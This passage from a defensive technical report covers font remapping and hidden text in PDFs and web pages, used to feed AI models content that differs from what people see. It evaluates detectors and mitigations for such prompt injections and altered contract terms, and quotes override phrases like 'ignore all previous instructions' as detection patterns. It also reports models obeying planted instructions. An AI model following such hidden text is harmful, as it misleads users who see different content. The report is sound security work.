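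The test needs more than a few words. In 100 random letters, the index has a standard deviation of about 0.003, so a value near 0.067 clearly stands out. A defender can't learn anything from the index of a single word. For example, "Maryland" has an index of 0.036, which looks random, while "Delaware" has an index of 0.071, which looks like English.

The probability score and the index are most useful together on long texts:

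| Stored text | Probability score | Index of coincidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | High | About 0.067 |
| English with each letter swapped for another | Low | About 0.067 |
| Random letters | Low | About 0.038 |
| English with "Delaware" in place of "Maryland" | High | About 0.067 |

The second row would also match articles that an honest publisher scrambles to stop scrapers. In the last row, neither measure reveals the change.

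Calculating probability scores for billions of pages also takes a lot of computing. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* considered using the scores for its survey of 1.2 billion addresses, but chose a phrase search because it needed far less.

### Deciphering a document without its font

The patterns that reveal a one-to-one substitution can also help undo it. In the example, "qxm" occurs twice and could be "the", the most common three-letter word in English. If it is, then q is t and m is e, so "qmb" begins with "te" and could be "tea" or "ten". Each correct guess fills in letters in other words, which makes those words easier to guess.

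The 26 letters can be substituted for one another in 26! ways, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so identifying the right substitution takes about 88 bits of information. English has roughly 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, so in theory 88 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters are enough to leave only one sensible reading. The example has 19 letters, so other readings may fit, but a page of a contract has thousands of letters, well over the 28 needed.

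A language model deciphered a document in this way in 2026. Tritium gave GPT-5.5 an early, fully scrambled version of its Noroboto contract through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model treated the stored codes as a substitution cipher and solved it. It also found a shortcut, because the testers had accidentally left the original character names in the font file. The model in Tritium's own software, which has no code-breaking tools, recovered the text too.

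One document shows that a model can decipher remapped text, but not how reliably. A less regular mapping makes the letter-count test less effective and the text harder to decipher. The codes in Tritium's contract would still look suspicious, because they come from Unicode's Private Use Area, which ordinary English text doesn't use.

Tritium's result also casts doubt on LayerX's claim that, without the font, an assistant could not decode the random-looking block on the dangerous BioShock page. LayerX itself calls the font a simple substitution cipher. If each visible character had only one stored code, a capable model might have deciphered the block.

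### When the stored text is ordinary prose

These tests miss the Maryland contract because its stored text is also a plausible contract. Suppose 20% of similar contracts specify Delaware law and 2% specify Maryland law. The stored sentence, which says "Delaware", is then ten times as probable as the one people see, so a detector that flags improbable text would be less likely to flag the altered contract than an unaltered one. A stored price of $1,000,000 is as ordinary as the $2,000,000 that people see.

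In this case, a warden who reads only one of the two views can do no better than chance. The rest of the contract may occasionally help, for instance if another clause still sends disputes to a court in Maryland. But genuine contracts sometimes contain such contradictions, and a careful forger would avoid them.

Tests on the page's image don't help either. They suit methods such as FontCode, which hides data in slightly altered letters. On an ordinary page, copies of a letter in the same font and size look almost identical on screen, so a detector could look for unexplained differences between them. Fridrich and colleagues advised against hiding messages in images with few colours, including images of fonts. Printing a page and then scanning or photographing it adds noise that makes small alterations harder to detect.

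A remapped font can draw "dog" with the same pixels as an ordinary font, so any test that uses only the image must give the same result for both pages.

### Classifiers for planted instructions

The nearest modern counterpart to these tests is the prompt-injection classifier, a program that estimates whether a text contains an attempt to redirect a language model. It examines the meaning of the text, so it can catch a fluent instruction that letter counts would miss. Its accuracy depends heavily on how the attack is worded. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that detectors based on known patterns caught about 92% of explicit commands to override earlier instructions, but only about 37% of subtle injections that resembled ordinary requests.

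Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared classifiers on 105,000 samples from 18 datasets:

| Detector | Indirect injections caught | Harmless samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| ProtectAI Guard v2 | 8% | 4.2% |
| Fomin's detector | 66.7% | 6.8% |

Another classifier, from the company Deepset, caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless samples, which is little better than flagging everything. Fomin's detector examines a language model's internal activity while the model processes the text, so it needs access that companies don't normally give their customers.

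Fomin also found that standard tests overstate how well such detectors work. Researchers often train and test a detector on different samples from the same datasets. Fomin trained the detector on all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset in turn. The chance that it scored a random attack above a random harmless text fell from 99.6% to 91.2%. On one dataset, its accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. The detector had partly learned to recognise the datasets, a problem much like cover-source mismatch in photographs.

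A classifier's confidence scores may not reveal these failures. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 missed 22% of indirect injections with harmful requests and 69% of those that hijacked the model's task. Its wrong answers had near-certain confidence scores, so having a person review only the uncertain cases would not catch them.

*BrowseSafe++* tests detectors on real injections from websites, each paired with a clean copy of the same page. These are four of the results for raw HTML, with the detection rates calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm figures:

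| Detector | Injected pages caught | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 80% | 4.0% |

The benchmark's developers trained a small model, BrowseSafe-Guard, on 29,500 of its page pairs and tested it on others. Fomin's results suggest it could do worse on pages collected differently. Running it costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading general models. At those prices, checking 1.2 billion pages would cost about $216,000 with BrowseSafe-Guard and between $23 million and $217 million with the general models.

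Even the detector's low false-alarm rate of 1.35% would be a problem on the open web. At the rate found in the Common Crawl survey, a million pages would contain about eight injections, while the detector would flag about 13,500 clean pages.

An attacker who keeps trying can also get past the classifier. BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.5% of the original injected pages when it protected an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. But attackers who had up to 64 attempts at each task succeeded in 84.2% of tasks, compared with 93.6% without the guard. On clean pages, the guard reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 97.9% to 91.2%.

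Using the agent's own model as the detector does not guarantee that the agent will ignore an attack. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model had flagged it in a separate detection test.

None of these figures measures how well classifiers find remapped text. BrowseSafe++ provides each page as HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree and a screenshot, and its developers checked that every injection appeared in all four. An instruction that a remapped font hides from human readers would fail this check because it would be missing from the screenshot. A text classifier could still flag the instruction, but it would give the same result if readers could see the instruction on the page. Even a perfect classifier would find no injection in the Maryland contract, because the contract doesn't contain one.

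## Does comparing the rendered page with its text find remapping?

Comparing the rendered page with its text can find remapping, including the altered word in the Maryland contract that statistical tests miss, but each existing tool finds only some kinds of mismatch. Legitimate documents also contain many mismatches, so most alarms on the open web would be false.

Some tools compare a passage of text with an image of the same part of the page, some check whether each font draws the right letters, and the rest search the file for suspicious structures without drawing anything.

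### Two visits to the same page

The idea comes from the detection of cloaking, where a website shows search engines one page and people another. *Cloaker Catcher* (Duan, Wang and Lee, 2017) describes a system in which a server visits a website five times, an hour apart, and a browser extension compares the results with the page the user received. The server can visit through Google Translate so that its visits appear to come from Google.

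To make the comparison fast, the system reduces each version of the page to a 64-bit fingerprint called a Simhash. It converts every word, and every sequence of two or three neighbouring words, into 64 bits. Each bit of the fingerprint is whichever value, one or zero, is more common at that position. Pages with mostly the same wording get similar fingerprints. The system makes a second fingerprint from the page's HTML tags. The repeated visits show how much a page normally changes, so a news site doesn't trigger an alarm whenever it publishes a new headline.

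Duan and colleagues tested the system on 6,503 pages, of which 1,195 were cloaked. It caught 97.1% of the cloaked pages and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the others. They had already removed pages that looked the same to both kinds of visitor, so the false alarm rate for all pages would be lower.

Like other detectors that compare downloads, this one misses remapped fonts. Murray points out that PhantomLint, which detects hidden prompts, uses a similar idea. It compares a page's text with an image of the page instead of comparing two downloads.

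### How PhantomLint works

PhantomLint checks PDFs and web pages in six steps:

1. It splits the document into short blocks of text.
2. It compares each block with ten phrases typical of hidden prompts, such as "ignore all previous instructions" and "give a positive review". A small language model scores how close they are in meaning, so the wording doesn't have to match exactly.
3. If a block looks suspicious, PhantomLint finds the smallest area of the page that contains it and draws that area as an image.
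4. OCR software reads the image.
5. PhantomLint lists the words that are in the block but missing from the OCR result.
6. It reports a hidden prompt if the missing words overlap with the suspicious phrase.

The small area in step 3 matters when a document about prompt injection quotes "ignore all previous instructions" visibly and also contains a hidden copy. A comparison of the whole page would find the words in the visible quotation and miss the hidden copy. Step 6 prevents a false alarm about the visible quotation.

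OCR software can also detect text that a person would miss. The program that Murray used could read nearly white letters on a white background, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR on them.

| Documents | Hidden prompts found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 26 synthetic files, each with a hidden prompt | 26 | – |
| 113 real documents with hidden prompts | 113 | – |
| 6 real documents with visible prompts | – | 0 |
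| 3,257 papers accepted by the ICML conference in 2025 | 0 | 3 |

The perfect score on real documents is little evidence that PhantomLint can detect prompts with unusual wording. Murray started with 17 preprints already known to contain hidden prompts and found the other documents by searching Google for typical phrases. Several of these phrases closely resemble the ones on PhantomLint's own list.

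All three false alarms came from OCR failures near text that resembled a prompt. Two involved letters outside the English alphabet, and the third very small type. The false alarm rate was 0.092%, but with only three cases the true rate for such papers could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.27%. Murray chose these papers because the conference's organisers had reported hidden prompts in some accepted papers, but PhantomLint found none. Authors may have removed the prompts before publication, or PhantomLint may have missed them.

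On a 2021 laptop, PhantomLint took an average of 68.25 seconds per paper, or about 62 hours for the whole set.

### What PhantomLint would miss

Murray tested remapping only with a font of blank shapes. PhantomLint should also catch a font that shows harmless words in place of the instruction, as in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, because the instruction's words would be missing from the OCR result.

PhantomLint would probably miss the Maryland contract. A sentence that chooses Delaware law doesn't resemble any of the ten phrases, so PhantomLint would never draw that part of the page. If it did, the comparison would work, because "Delaware" is in the text and missing from the image.

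The obvious remedy is to skip step 2 and check every block, but then any OCR mistake could cause an alarm. When the DAISY Consortium converted a 317-page report with several programs, ABBYY FineReader, a traditional OCR program, made seven errors in about 68,000 words. At that rate, if errors are independent, 64% of honest 10,000-word contracts would contain at least one error. Six of the seven errors disappeared when the program was told that the report contained French. At that lower rate, about 14% of contracts would still contain an error, far above 0.092%.

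PhantomLint also compares in only one direction, from the text to the image:

| Case | Words in the text but not in the image | Words in the image but not in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in white text | The instruction | None |
| "Delaware" displayed as "Maryland" | Delaware | Maryland |
| Clause that exists only as a picture | None | The clause |

The last row is a human-only message, which PhantomLint has no step to detect. A tool for contracts would need to compare the rendered page and its text in both directions. It would also need to compare numbers, since an altered price may matter more than any altered word. PhantomLint ignores numbers when it looks for hidden words.

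### The same letters in a different order

One of Liu and Ming's test files displays "ABC", while some software extracts "CAB". They write that this kind of mismatch is "invisible to any diff-based integrity check" because both strings contain the same letters, but only a check that ignores the order of the letters would miss it.

Edit distance takes order into account. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. Deleting the C at the front of "CAB" and adding one at the end gives "ABC", so the distance between them is two. PhantomLint's simpler comparison would also detect this difference, because it treats each word as a unit and the word "CAB" is missing from the image. But it would not detect whole words changing places. For example, "the buyer pays the seller" and "the seller pays the buyer" contain the same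 words. Duan and colleagues addressed this by including sequences of two and three words in their fingerprints.

The order in which software extracts text can also cause false alarms. In Liu and Ming's two-column example, where some software extracts A, C, E, B, D, F, the edit distance from the visible order is 4 for six letters. For "CAB" and "ABC", it is 2 for three letters, so both pairs differ by two thirds of their length. The score therefore can't distinguish a difference caused by a font from one caused by an ordinary page layout. A check can avoid many of these false alarms by comparing each piece of text with the image at the same position on the page, as PhantomLint does with its small areas.

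The check also has to use the same extraction software as the language model. For the "ABC" file, a check built on PDFium would find nothing wrong, while a model that gets its text from MuPDF would receive "CAB".

### Checking the font

Markwood and colleagues proposed reading each letter shape only once, because a long document uses the same few shapes thousands of times. In a patent filing by the same team, *Content masking attacks against information-based services* (Liu, Lu and colleagues), the software takes a character code from the document, draws it with the embedded font, runs OCR on the drawing and compares the result with the code.

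A font can hold up to 65,536 characters. Drawing them all would take longer than reading the page, so the software first lists the characters the document uses in each font. This leaves between 100 and 2,000 shapes to read, compared with 50,000 to 75,000 characters in the full document.

The method also makes a small change easier to see. Suppose a contract has 60,000 characters and stores "Delaware" where people see "Maryland". Seven of the eight letters have the wrong shape, and they make up about 0.01% of the document's characters. Ordinary OCR errors could easily hide them in a single accuracy score for the whole text. If the document uses 200 shapes across its fonts, the same seven make up 3.5% of those shapes.

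Some letters look so alike that OCR confuses them even in a font that hasn't been remapped. Markwood and colleagues run OCR on fonts in advance, list the letters it confuses, such as the Icelandic þ read as p or ã read as a, and accept those pairs. Each accepted pair reduces false alarms, but the check can then no longer detect a font that swaps those two letters on purpose.

Single letters are also harder to read than words. NeoSmart's *EFTA00400459 has been cracked, DBC12.pdf liberated*, an article about recovering a file from a scan of its encoded text, explains that OCR programs generally try to form sensible words from the characters they recognise. They can't use surrounding letters to identify a character that stands alone, and in many fonts a capital I, a small l and the digit 1 look nearly identical.

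Markwood and colleagues found their check faster and more accurate than OCR of the whole document. Their test files had between 5% and 30% of their characters masked, a much larger share than one altered word would make up in a contract.

### Noroboto's alphabet test

Tritium built a simpler check for embedded fonts after its experiments with altered contracts. The software draws 80 characters with the font: "the quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" without spaces, in small letters and then in capitals, followed by the ten digits. OCR reads the picture, and the software calculates

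accuracy = 1 − (edit distance between the expected and recognised text) / (number of characters).

One of Tritium's test fonts swaps M and D. If the swap affects only the capitals and OCR reads everything else correctly, two of the 80 characters are wrong and the accuracy is 1 − 2/80 = 0.975. Tritium treats any score below 1 as a possible sign of deception. Google's Noto font scored exactly 1.

Tritium reports test results for only those two fonts, so the false alarm rate is unknown. It could be high, because a single OCR error is enough to make a legitimate font fail. If OCR misreads one character in 1,000, about 8% of legitimate fonts would fail. Many PDFs also embed only the letters they use, so a test of the whole alphabet would find letters missing from those fonts. Markwood and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it draws only the characters in the document.

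The test covers only unaccented letters and digits, and Tritium acknowledges that the test can't guarantee detection. It doesn't examine the private-use codes in Tritium's other two contracts, but a program can find those without OCR.

A font check cannot find white text, because the letters have the right shapes and only their colour hides them. It also cannot find a false ActualText entry in a PDF, which replaces the extracted text without involving the font. To catch these as well, a defender needs to compare the rendered page with its extracted text or inspect the file.

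### Inspecting the file without drawing it

Some PDF software tries to remove hidden text by checking the file's structure. Liu and Ming tested OpenDataLoader, the only publicly available extractor in their study with advertised filters against prompt injection. It removed 3 of the 11 kinds of hidden text: tiny text, text with no height and text on a layer that is switched off. It kept the other eight kinds, as well as the false text from ToUnicode remapping. The chatbot Kimi usually dropped hidden paragraphs but often kept a few hidden characters at the end of a visible line.

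Liu and Ming then wrote their own scanner. It looks for features such as replacement text, text that the file marks as invisible, and fonts with missing character tables. It takes less than 0.3 seconds per academic paper, while rendering the pages and reading them with OCR takes more than 20 seconds on the same computer.

The scanner flagged all 25 of its developers' test files, but they had written its rules for those files. It also flagged five of seven samples from an independent set of tools for hiding prompts in PDFs. The two it missed used document metadata and zero-width characters, which it isn't designed to find.

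To estimate false alarms, Liu and Ming ran the scanner on two large collections that they assumed to be harmless:

| What the scanner reported | 5,000 PDFs from the web | 4,722 academic papers |
|---|---|---|
| Text declared separately from the visible letters | 0.46% | 0.02% |
| Hidden text | 0.48% | 0.11% |
| Unclear reading order | 1.53% | 3.08% |
| Missing font information | 0.24% | 6.81% |

The 6.81% comes to about 320 papers. Liu and Ming opened 30 of these at random and found only harmless fonts without a ToUnicode table, mostly in papers made with TeX. A sample of 30 is too small to rule out a few malicious papers among the rest, but TeX is a convincing explanation for most of the 320.

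Liu and Ming recommend using the scanner to choose which files need a full comparison. The scanner flagged at most about 10% of the academic papers, and running OCR on only those would cut the average time from more than 20 seconds to roughly 2.3. However, any altered file that the scanner missed would never be compared.

### Can a detector learn what hidden text looks like?

A program can also learn from examples which file structures accompany hidden instructions. *CrackedPDFs*, published in July 2026, provides 29,322 generated PDFs for this purpose. One third contain hidden instructions, and the rest are harmless. Some of the harmless files are close variants of those with hidden instructions, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising a type of document.

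The best detector combined the extracted text with details of how the file draws it, such as position, size and colour. It found 971 of 973 altered files in the test set and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones, or 4%. The published accuracy on matched pairs implies that nearly all these false alarms were among the 973 close variants, so the detector flagged about 8% of those and almost none of the ordinary clean files.

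Neither the extracted text nor the structure was enough alone. Prompt Guard, which read only the text, found about 25% of the altered files. The better of two models trained only on structure had an F1 score of 0.651, compared with 0.960 for the combined detector. F1 combines the share of altered files found with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. Another text-only model scored perfectly, but it had learned to recognise markers left by the program that made the files.

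The benchmark's altered files use white, tiny, invisible or misplaced text. None uses a remapped font, so the results don't show whether a trained detector can find remapping. On one hiding method left out of its training data, a message spelled out by selected letters, the detector gave the altered file a higher score than its harmless partner only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A comparison check doesn't need training examples of each hiding method, because it looks for the difference that hiding creates between the rendered page and its text.

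### Mismatches that nobody intended

Comparing the two can turn up many differences even in a document with no deliberate remapping. In the DAISY Consortium's conversion test, the text that Adobe Acrobat extracted from the 317-page report differed from the text that Google's Gemini read from the page images in 3.34% of words, or roughly 2,300 out of 70,000.

DAISY found that most of the differences came from errors in the stored text. In about 478 cases, the text kept a hyphen from the end of a line, as in "estab-lished". In about 175 cases, a faulty ToUnicode table made a capital V, I or X lowercase, so the page showed "COVID" and the software read "COvID". These two groups explain only about 650 of the differences, and DAISY doesn't give counts for most of the rest.

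The 175 errors are glyph remapping that no attacker caused. The visible letter differs from the declared letter, as it does in an altered contract, so a check that reports these errors is working correctly. Tritium's alphabet test would not count them, because it converts all letters to lowercase before comparing.

Other innocent differences have more ordinary causes:

- *Equivalent codes.* Unicode can store é as one code point or as an e followed by a separate accent. *Institutional Books* (2026), which describes a system for cleaning up scanned books, reports that OCR programs also treat ligatures, dashes and quotation marks inconsistently. Unicode normalisation, which converts equivalent codes to a single form, removes some of these differences. It keeps the Latin a and the Cyrillic а separate, so a check can still report a look-alike letter.
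- *Missing information.* When a PDF has no reliable character table, software can only use OCR or make an informed guess, according to Oracle's *PDF Support Tech Note*.
- *Icon fonts.* Some websites store an ordinary letter or a private-use code and draw it as a symbol, such as a magnifying glass for a search button.
- *Protection from scrapers.* Some sites disguise digits with a custom font. *WebFovea* (2026), a paper about an agent that reads websites from screenshots, describes one where only 3.5% of a line was disguised, but that part was the number the agent needed.
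- *Labels and moving content.* *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) collected mismatches from 38 live websites. Some buttons had a label for screen readers that differed from the visible one. In other cases, a clock or counter changed after the software had saved the text but before it took the screenshot.

A check can avoid the clock problem by saving the text and the image at the same moment, and it can ignore known icons. The disguised digits are harder to dismiss, because an honest shop and a dishonest one can use the same kind of font.

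The result also depends on the OCR software. In DAISY's test, every tool that used a language model changed the report's misprint "theme" to "them" in at least some runs. If a file stored "them" and displayed "theme", such a tool could read the image as "them" and miss the mismatch. Language models can also create false mismatches, as when Mistral's OCR service turned the place name Portapique into "Portuguese" in all five runs. ABBYY FineReader, which has no language model, kept both words as printed, so a traditional program seems the better choice for a comparison check.

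### How many alarms would be real?

Whether a false alarm rate is acceptable depends on how rare the attacks are. Let p be the share of pages with a hidden instruction, d the share of those that a detector finds, and f the share of clean pages that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are real is

pd / [pd + (1 − p)f].

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found instructions on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages. Suppose a detector finds every one of them and has PhantomLint's false alarm rate of 0.092%. In a million pages, it would raise about 8 real alarms and 921 false ones, so 0.9% of the alarms would be real. Across all 1.2 billion pages, it would raise about 1.1 million false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag at most about one clean page in 124,000.

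The calculation applies a false alarm rate measured on machine-learning papers in PDF to a survey of web pages. Web pages have more icons, animations and custom fonts, so their false alarm rate could be much higher. PhantomLint would also miss many of the instructions in the survey, because they were in server headers and comments, which it doesn't check. The survey counted hidden and visible instructions of every kind, so the share of pages with a remapped font must be smaller than the share it reported.

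The same detector could be useful where attacks are more common. If one job application in 200 contained a hidden prompt, and PhantomLint found them all with the same false alarm rate, about 85% of its alarms would be real. The one-in-200 rate is invented, but Murray did find 65 CVs with hidden prompts through ordinary web searches.

Alarms from a comparison check are also quick to review, because the software can show both versions of the text. Most people could dismiss a mismatch between "COvID" and "COVID" at a glance, and would look more closely at one between "Delaware" and "Maryland". But even at ten seconds per alarm, one person would need about 3,100 hours to review the alarms from 1.2 billion pages.

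## Can the channel be closed without detecting each use of it?

Software can close the channel without detecting each use of it, by giving the model only the text that appears on the rendered page. A remapped font then can't make the model read different words from those a person sees. The measure works only if the software applies it to every page, and it doesn't remove visible instructions. Simpler measures, such as replacing fonts or requiring a stricter PDF standard, close only part of the channel.

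### Rewriting all the traffic

A *traffic normaliser* is an active warden for a computer network. It sits where traffic enters an organisation and rewrites packets into a standard form, whether or not they look suspicious. It does this so that a monitoring program and the computer it protects interpret the traffic the same way.

Suppose an attacker sends the letters "cat", then sends "dog" as if resending the same three letters. Some computers keep the first version and others the second, so the monitoring program can't determine which word the receiving computer accepted. A normaliser stores "cat" and overwrites "dog" with it, so the program and the computer both receive "cat". This works without identifying which word the attacker wanted the computer to accept, or detecting whether there was an attack.

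Some of this rewriting is harmless. Packets contain padding that receivers ignore, so standardising it does not affect the message, according to Handley, Paxson and Kreibich in *Network Intrusion Detection* (2001). Other changes cause problems. Each packet carries a number that limits how far it can travel. Raising a low number helps the packet reach its destination but breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that relies on low numbers.

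In *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) use the term *minimal requisite fidelity* for the right amount of rewriting, which leaves enough of the signal for legitimate users but not enough for a hidden message. A warden can completely remove certain hidden channels from network traffic because protocols have written rules for what each field means. Images have no such rules, so the warden can only add noise and hope that people still find the result acceptable.

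A page has exact rules for its stored characters but none for how people read the shapes it displays. A warden can make the stored text and the displayed picture agree by keeping the picture and reading the text from it, or by keeping the text and redrawing the picture.

### Reading only the picture

A model that receives only the page's image, or text extracted from it by OCR, never gets the false stored text. Liu and Ming consider this the strongest defence against mismatched PDFs, provided the software applies it consistently.

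A network monitor that can't keep up with the traffic lets some of it pass unchecked, which engineers call *failing open*. A normaliser can *fail closed*, because all the traffic passes through it and it can block what it can't process. Gemini's web chat in effect failed open when it switched to extracted text at a file length somewhere between 80 and 120 pages. To fail closed, it would have had to reject the long file, or at least ask the user before changing methods.

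Using OCR only as a fallback doesn't close the channel either. According to *CrackedPDFs*, many document systems extract the stored text and have OCR as a fallback. If OCR runs only when extraction fails, it won't run on the altered contract, because extraction produces a readable "Delaware".

The main drawback of rendering and OCR is computing time. Liu and Ming measured 20 seconds per PDF, and at that rate a million files would take one computer more than 230 days. The model also loses link addresses and document structure, and may misread some words.

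### Instructions that remain visible

A model that reads the picture still sees visible instructions, but models seem less likely to obey instructions in an image than in text. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of conflicting requests, one in text and the other in an image. For example, one request was for a sentence about a cat and the other for a sentence about a dog. Depending on the model, the text request was followed 2 to 300 times as often as the image request.

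Pictionary, a defence based on this difference, turns all untrusted text into a plain black-on-white image before the model reads it. It was tested against automated attackers that revised their attempts and seven human experts, who spent 144 hours on it. On tasks for tool-using agents, the worst-case attack success rate fell from 83.3% to 31.0% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 97.6% to 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

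Pictionary also gives the model a picture, but it draws that picture from text that software has already extracted, so it does not close the font channel. A model reading the altered contract would see a clear picture of the word "Delaware". White text would turn black and become easier for the model to read. To stop remapping, a defender has to render the original page with the page's own fonts.

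Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, found that the protection from images depends on the model and on what the instruction asks for. They inserted commands into 191 documents and gave six models each document both as text and as page images. One command told the model to add a marker after its answer, and another told it to replace the answer with a fixed phrase. These are the results for four of the models:

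| Model | Added the marker: text → images | Replaced the answer: text → images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% → 5.0% | 98.7% → 78.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0% → 0% | 29.5% → 1.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0% → 47.3% | 30.6% → 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.5% → 0% | 0.9% → 0% |

A defender who tested Qwen only with the marker would wrongly conclude that images had nearly solved the problem. Larger type and sharper images each made Qwen more likely to replace its answer, by more than 25 percentage points. Coarse images made Qwen less likely to obey hidden instructions, but also less accurate on ordinary questions.

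OCR text and page images both prevent remapping, but Qwen followed visible instructions far more often when it received an OCR transcript of a page than when it received the page's image. However, on questions that required combining two passages, Qwen's score was 38% lower with images than with text, and GPT-5-nano's was 11% lower. Three of the other four models had no loss.

Neither defence is likely to last. Zhang and colleagues found that training a model on harmless instructions in images made it more likely to follow instructions in images generally. Developers who want their models to follow a handwritten to-do list may unintentionally weaken this protection.

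### Redrawing the page in a trusted font

The opposite approach keeps the stored text and changes what the person sees. If the browser ignores a page's own fonts and uses a trusted one, the cat/dog page shows "cat" to the person as well as the model. The Word version of the altered contract shows "Delaware", which a lawyer can then question. On LayerX's page, the person sees a meaningless string instead of the dangerous command.

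The trusted font doesn't require any detection, but it also changes legitimate pages. A search button may show a letter or an empty box instead of a magnifying glass. Shops that use remapped fonts to hide prices from scrapers would show customers the underlying characters instead of the prices. The font also needs glyphs for every writing system its users read.

PDFs are harder to redraw because the viewer first has to convert each code to a character with the ToUnicode table. Some academic papers lack that table, so the viewer would have to guess the characters.

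A trusted font doesn't affect white text, off-screen text or HTML comments. Page authors can switch to these if remapping stops working. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) describes a similar problem in networks, where some covert channels automatically adjust to get past new filters.

### Showing people what the model received

A service can also leave the page unchanged and show the user the exact text it gave to the model. This covers every kind of machine-only message, including comments and white text, and it doesn't break legitimate pages. But it works only if the user reads the text, and few people who have read a 60-page contract will then read the model's copy. Human-only messages are harder to spot this way, since the user has to notice that a clause is missing.

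A shorter display may be more useful. If the model answers "Delaware", the service could show the stored sentence the model relied on beside a picture of the same part of the page, so the user would have to compare only two sentences.

The text shown to the user has to be the text the model received. Liu and Ming report a case in which Kimi's web chat showed the output of one PDF library but gave an answer inconsistent with it. If a separate extraction is run only for the display, the user could see reassuring text while the model works from something else.

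### Rejecting embedded fonts

A company could refuse any document with embedded fonts. This would stop the altered Word contract, which depends on them, but it would not reliably stop altered PDFs, because a false ToUnicode or ActualText entry doesn't require any change to the letter shapes.

The rule would also reject many of the best-prepared documents. Hendall explains that even the basic level of PDF/A requires embedded fonts, so that a file looks the same decades later. A company therefore can't reject embedded fonts and also require PDF/A-2u. The accessibility standard PDF/UA has a similar font requirement, and the PDF Association's *Matterhorn Protocol checks*, a list of tests for that standard, count visible text in a font that isn't embedded as a failure.

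### Can a validator tell whether a ToUnicode table is true?

Hendall recommends PDF/A-2u, the level that requires correct ToUnicode tables, for archives that software will read. This should prevent many accidental errors, since extraction programs no longer have to guess what a code means. It can stop deliberate errors only if someone checks the tables.

The automatic tests for related standards check only that a mapping exists:

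- A validation report in Apache Tika's collection lists 21 failures of a PDF/A-1 rule that most fonts must include a ToUnicode entry.
- A report from Equalify, an accessibility project, lists failures of a PDF/UA-2 rule that fonts must define a map from every code they use to Unicode.
- The Matterhorn Protocol's machine test for character mappings fails a file if a code "cannot be mapped to Unicode".

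A table that maps a visible "R" to "A" would pass all three tests, because the entry exists and "A" is a valid character.

The PDF Association treats a false mapping as an error. In its example *G2_F02 Special character with incorrect Unicode mapping*, a file shows a white arrow in a black circle but maps it to a greater-than sign. The test is to "check that the extractable characters match their visual appearance". A companion example, *G2_F01 Special character missing Unicode mapping*, lists separate tests for whether software can derive Unicode from the text and whether the result matches what is visible.

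The second test requires a person or a program to look at the shapes. A validator could do this with OCR, but it would then be a comparison check, with the same false alarms and missed letters. Without that step, a PDF/A-2u certificate is little evidence that people and models read the same words in a contract.

PDF/A-2u also wouldn't help with web pages or Word files. Nor would it stop white text in a PDF. The measures differ most clearly when applied to the same four cases:

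| Measure | Remapped font on a web page | False ToUnicode table in a PDF | White text | Visible instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads only the rendered page | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Still reaches the model |
| Person sees a trusted font | Stops it | Stops it if the viewer draws the declared text | No effect | No effect |
| Person sees the model's text | Reveals it to careful readers | Reveals it to careful readers | Reveals it to careful readers | Already visible |
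| Company rejects embedded fonts | Stops it | No reliable effect | No effect | No effect |
| Company requires PDF/A-2u | Does not apply | Stops it only if someone checks the shapes | No effect | No effect |

### Why a speed limit doesn't help

Covert-channel engineers often accept a channel they can't close, as long as it is slow. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the US Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria from the 1980s, calls a channel acceptable in most settings if it carries less than 1 bit per second. It classes more than 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It also says that, where possible, a system should be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

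These limits are a compromise, because slowing down a covert channel often slows down the computer for everyone else. They make sense against someone trying to steal a large file, since one megabyte takes about 93 days to leak at 1 bit per second.

A hidden instruction is much shorter. Sixty characters at eight bits each are at most 480 bits, which would take eight minutes to send at 1 bit per second, but a web page delivers them all at once. If a user opens one such page a day, the channel averages at most one bit every three minutes. It would pass the guideline's limit and would not need to be recorded, even though the model would receive a complete instruction every day.

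Changing a fact takes even less information. Choosing one of the 50 US states requires log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits, which is enough to give a lawyer the wrong governing law for a contract. Delaying the contract by an hour would lower the channel's rate but leave the wrong state in place. Adding enough noise to destroy the word "Delaware" would also destroy the rest of the contract.

Moskowitz and Kang argue in *Covert Channels* that a channel's capacity, or speed, is not enough to judge its threat, and they propose also using a "small message criterion". A later *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* distinguishes systems that a small, fixed amount of information can compromise from those that only a continuous flow can compromise. A model that reads contracts or web pages is in the first group, so a defender has to limit what a single message can do.

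### Limiting what an agent can do afterwards

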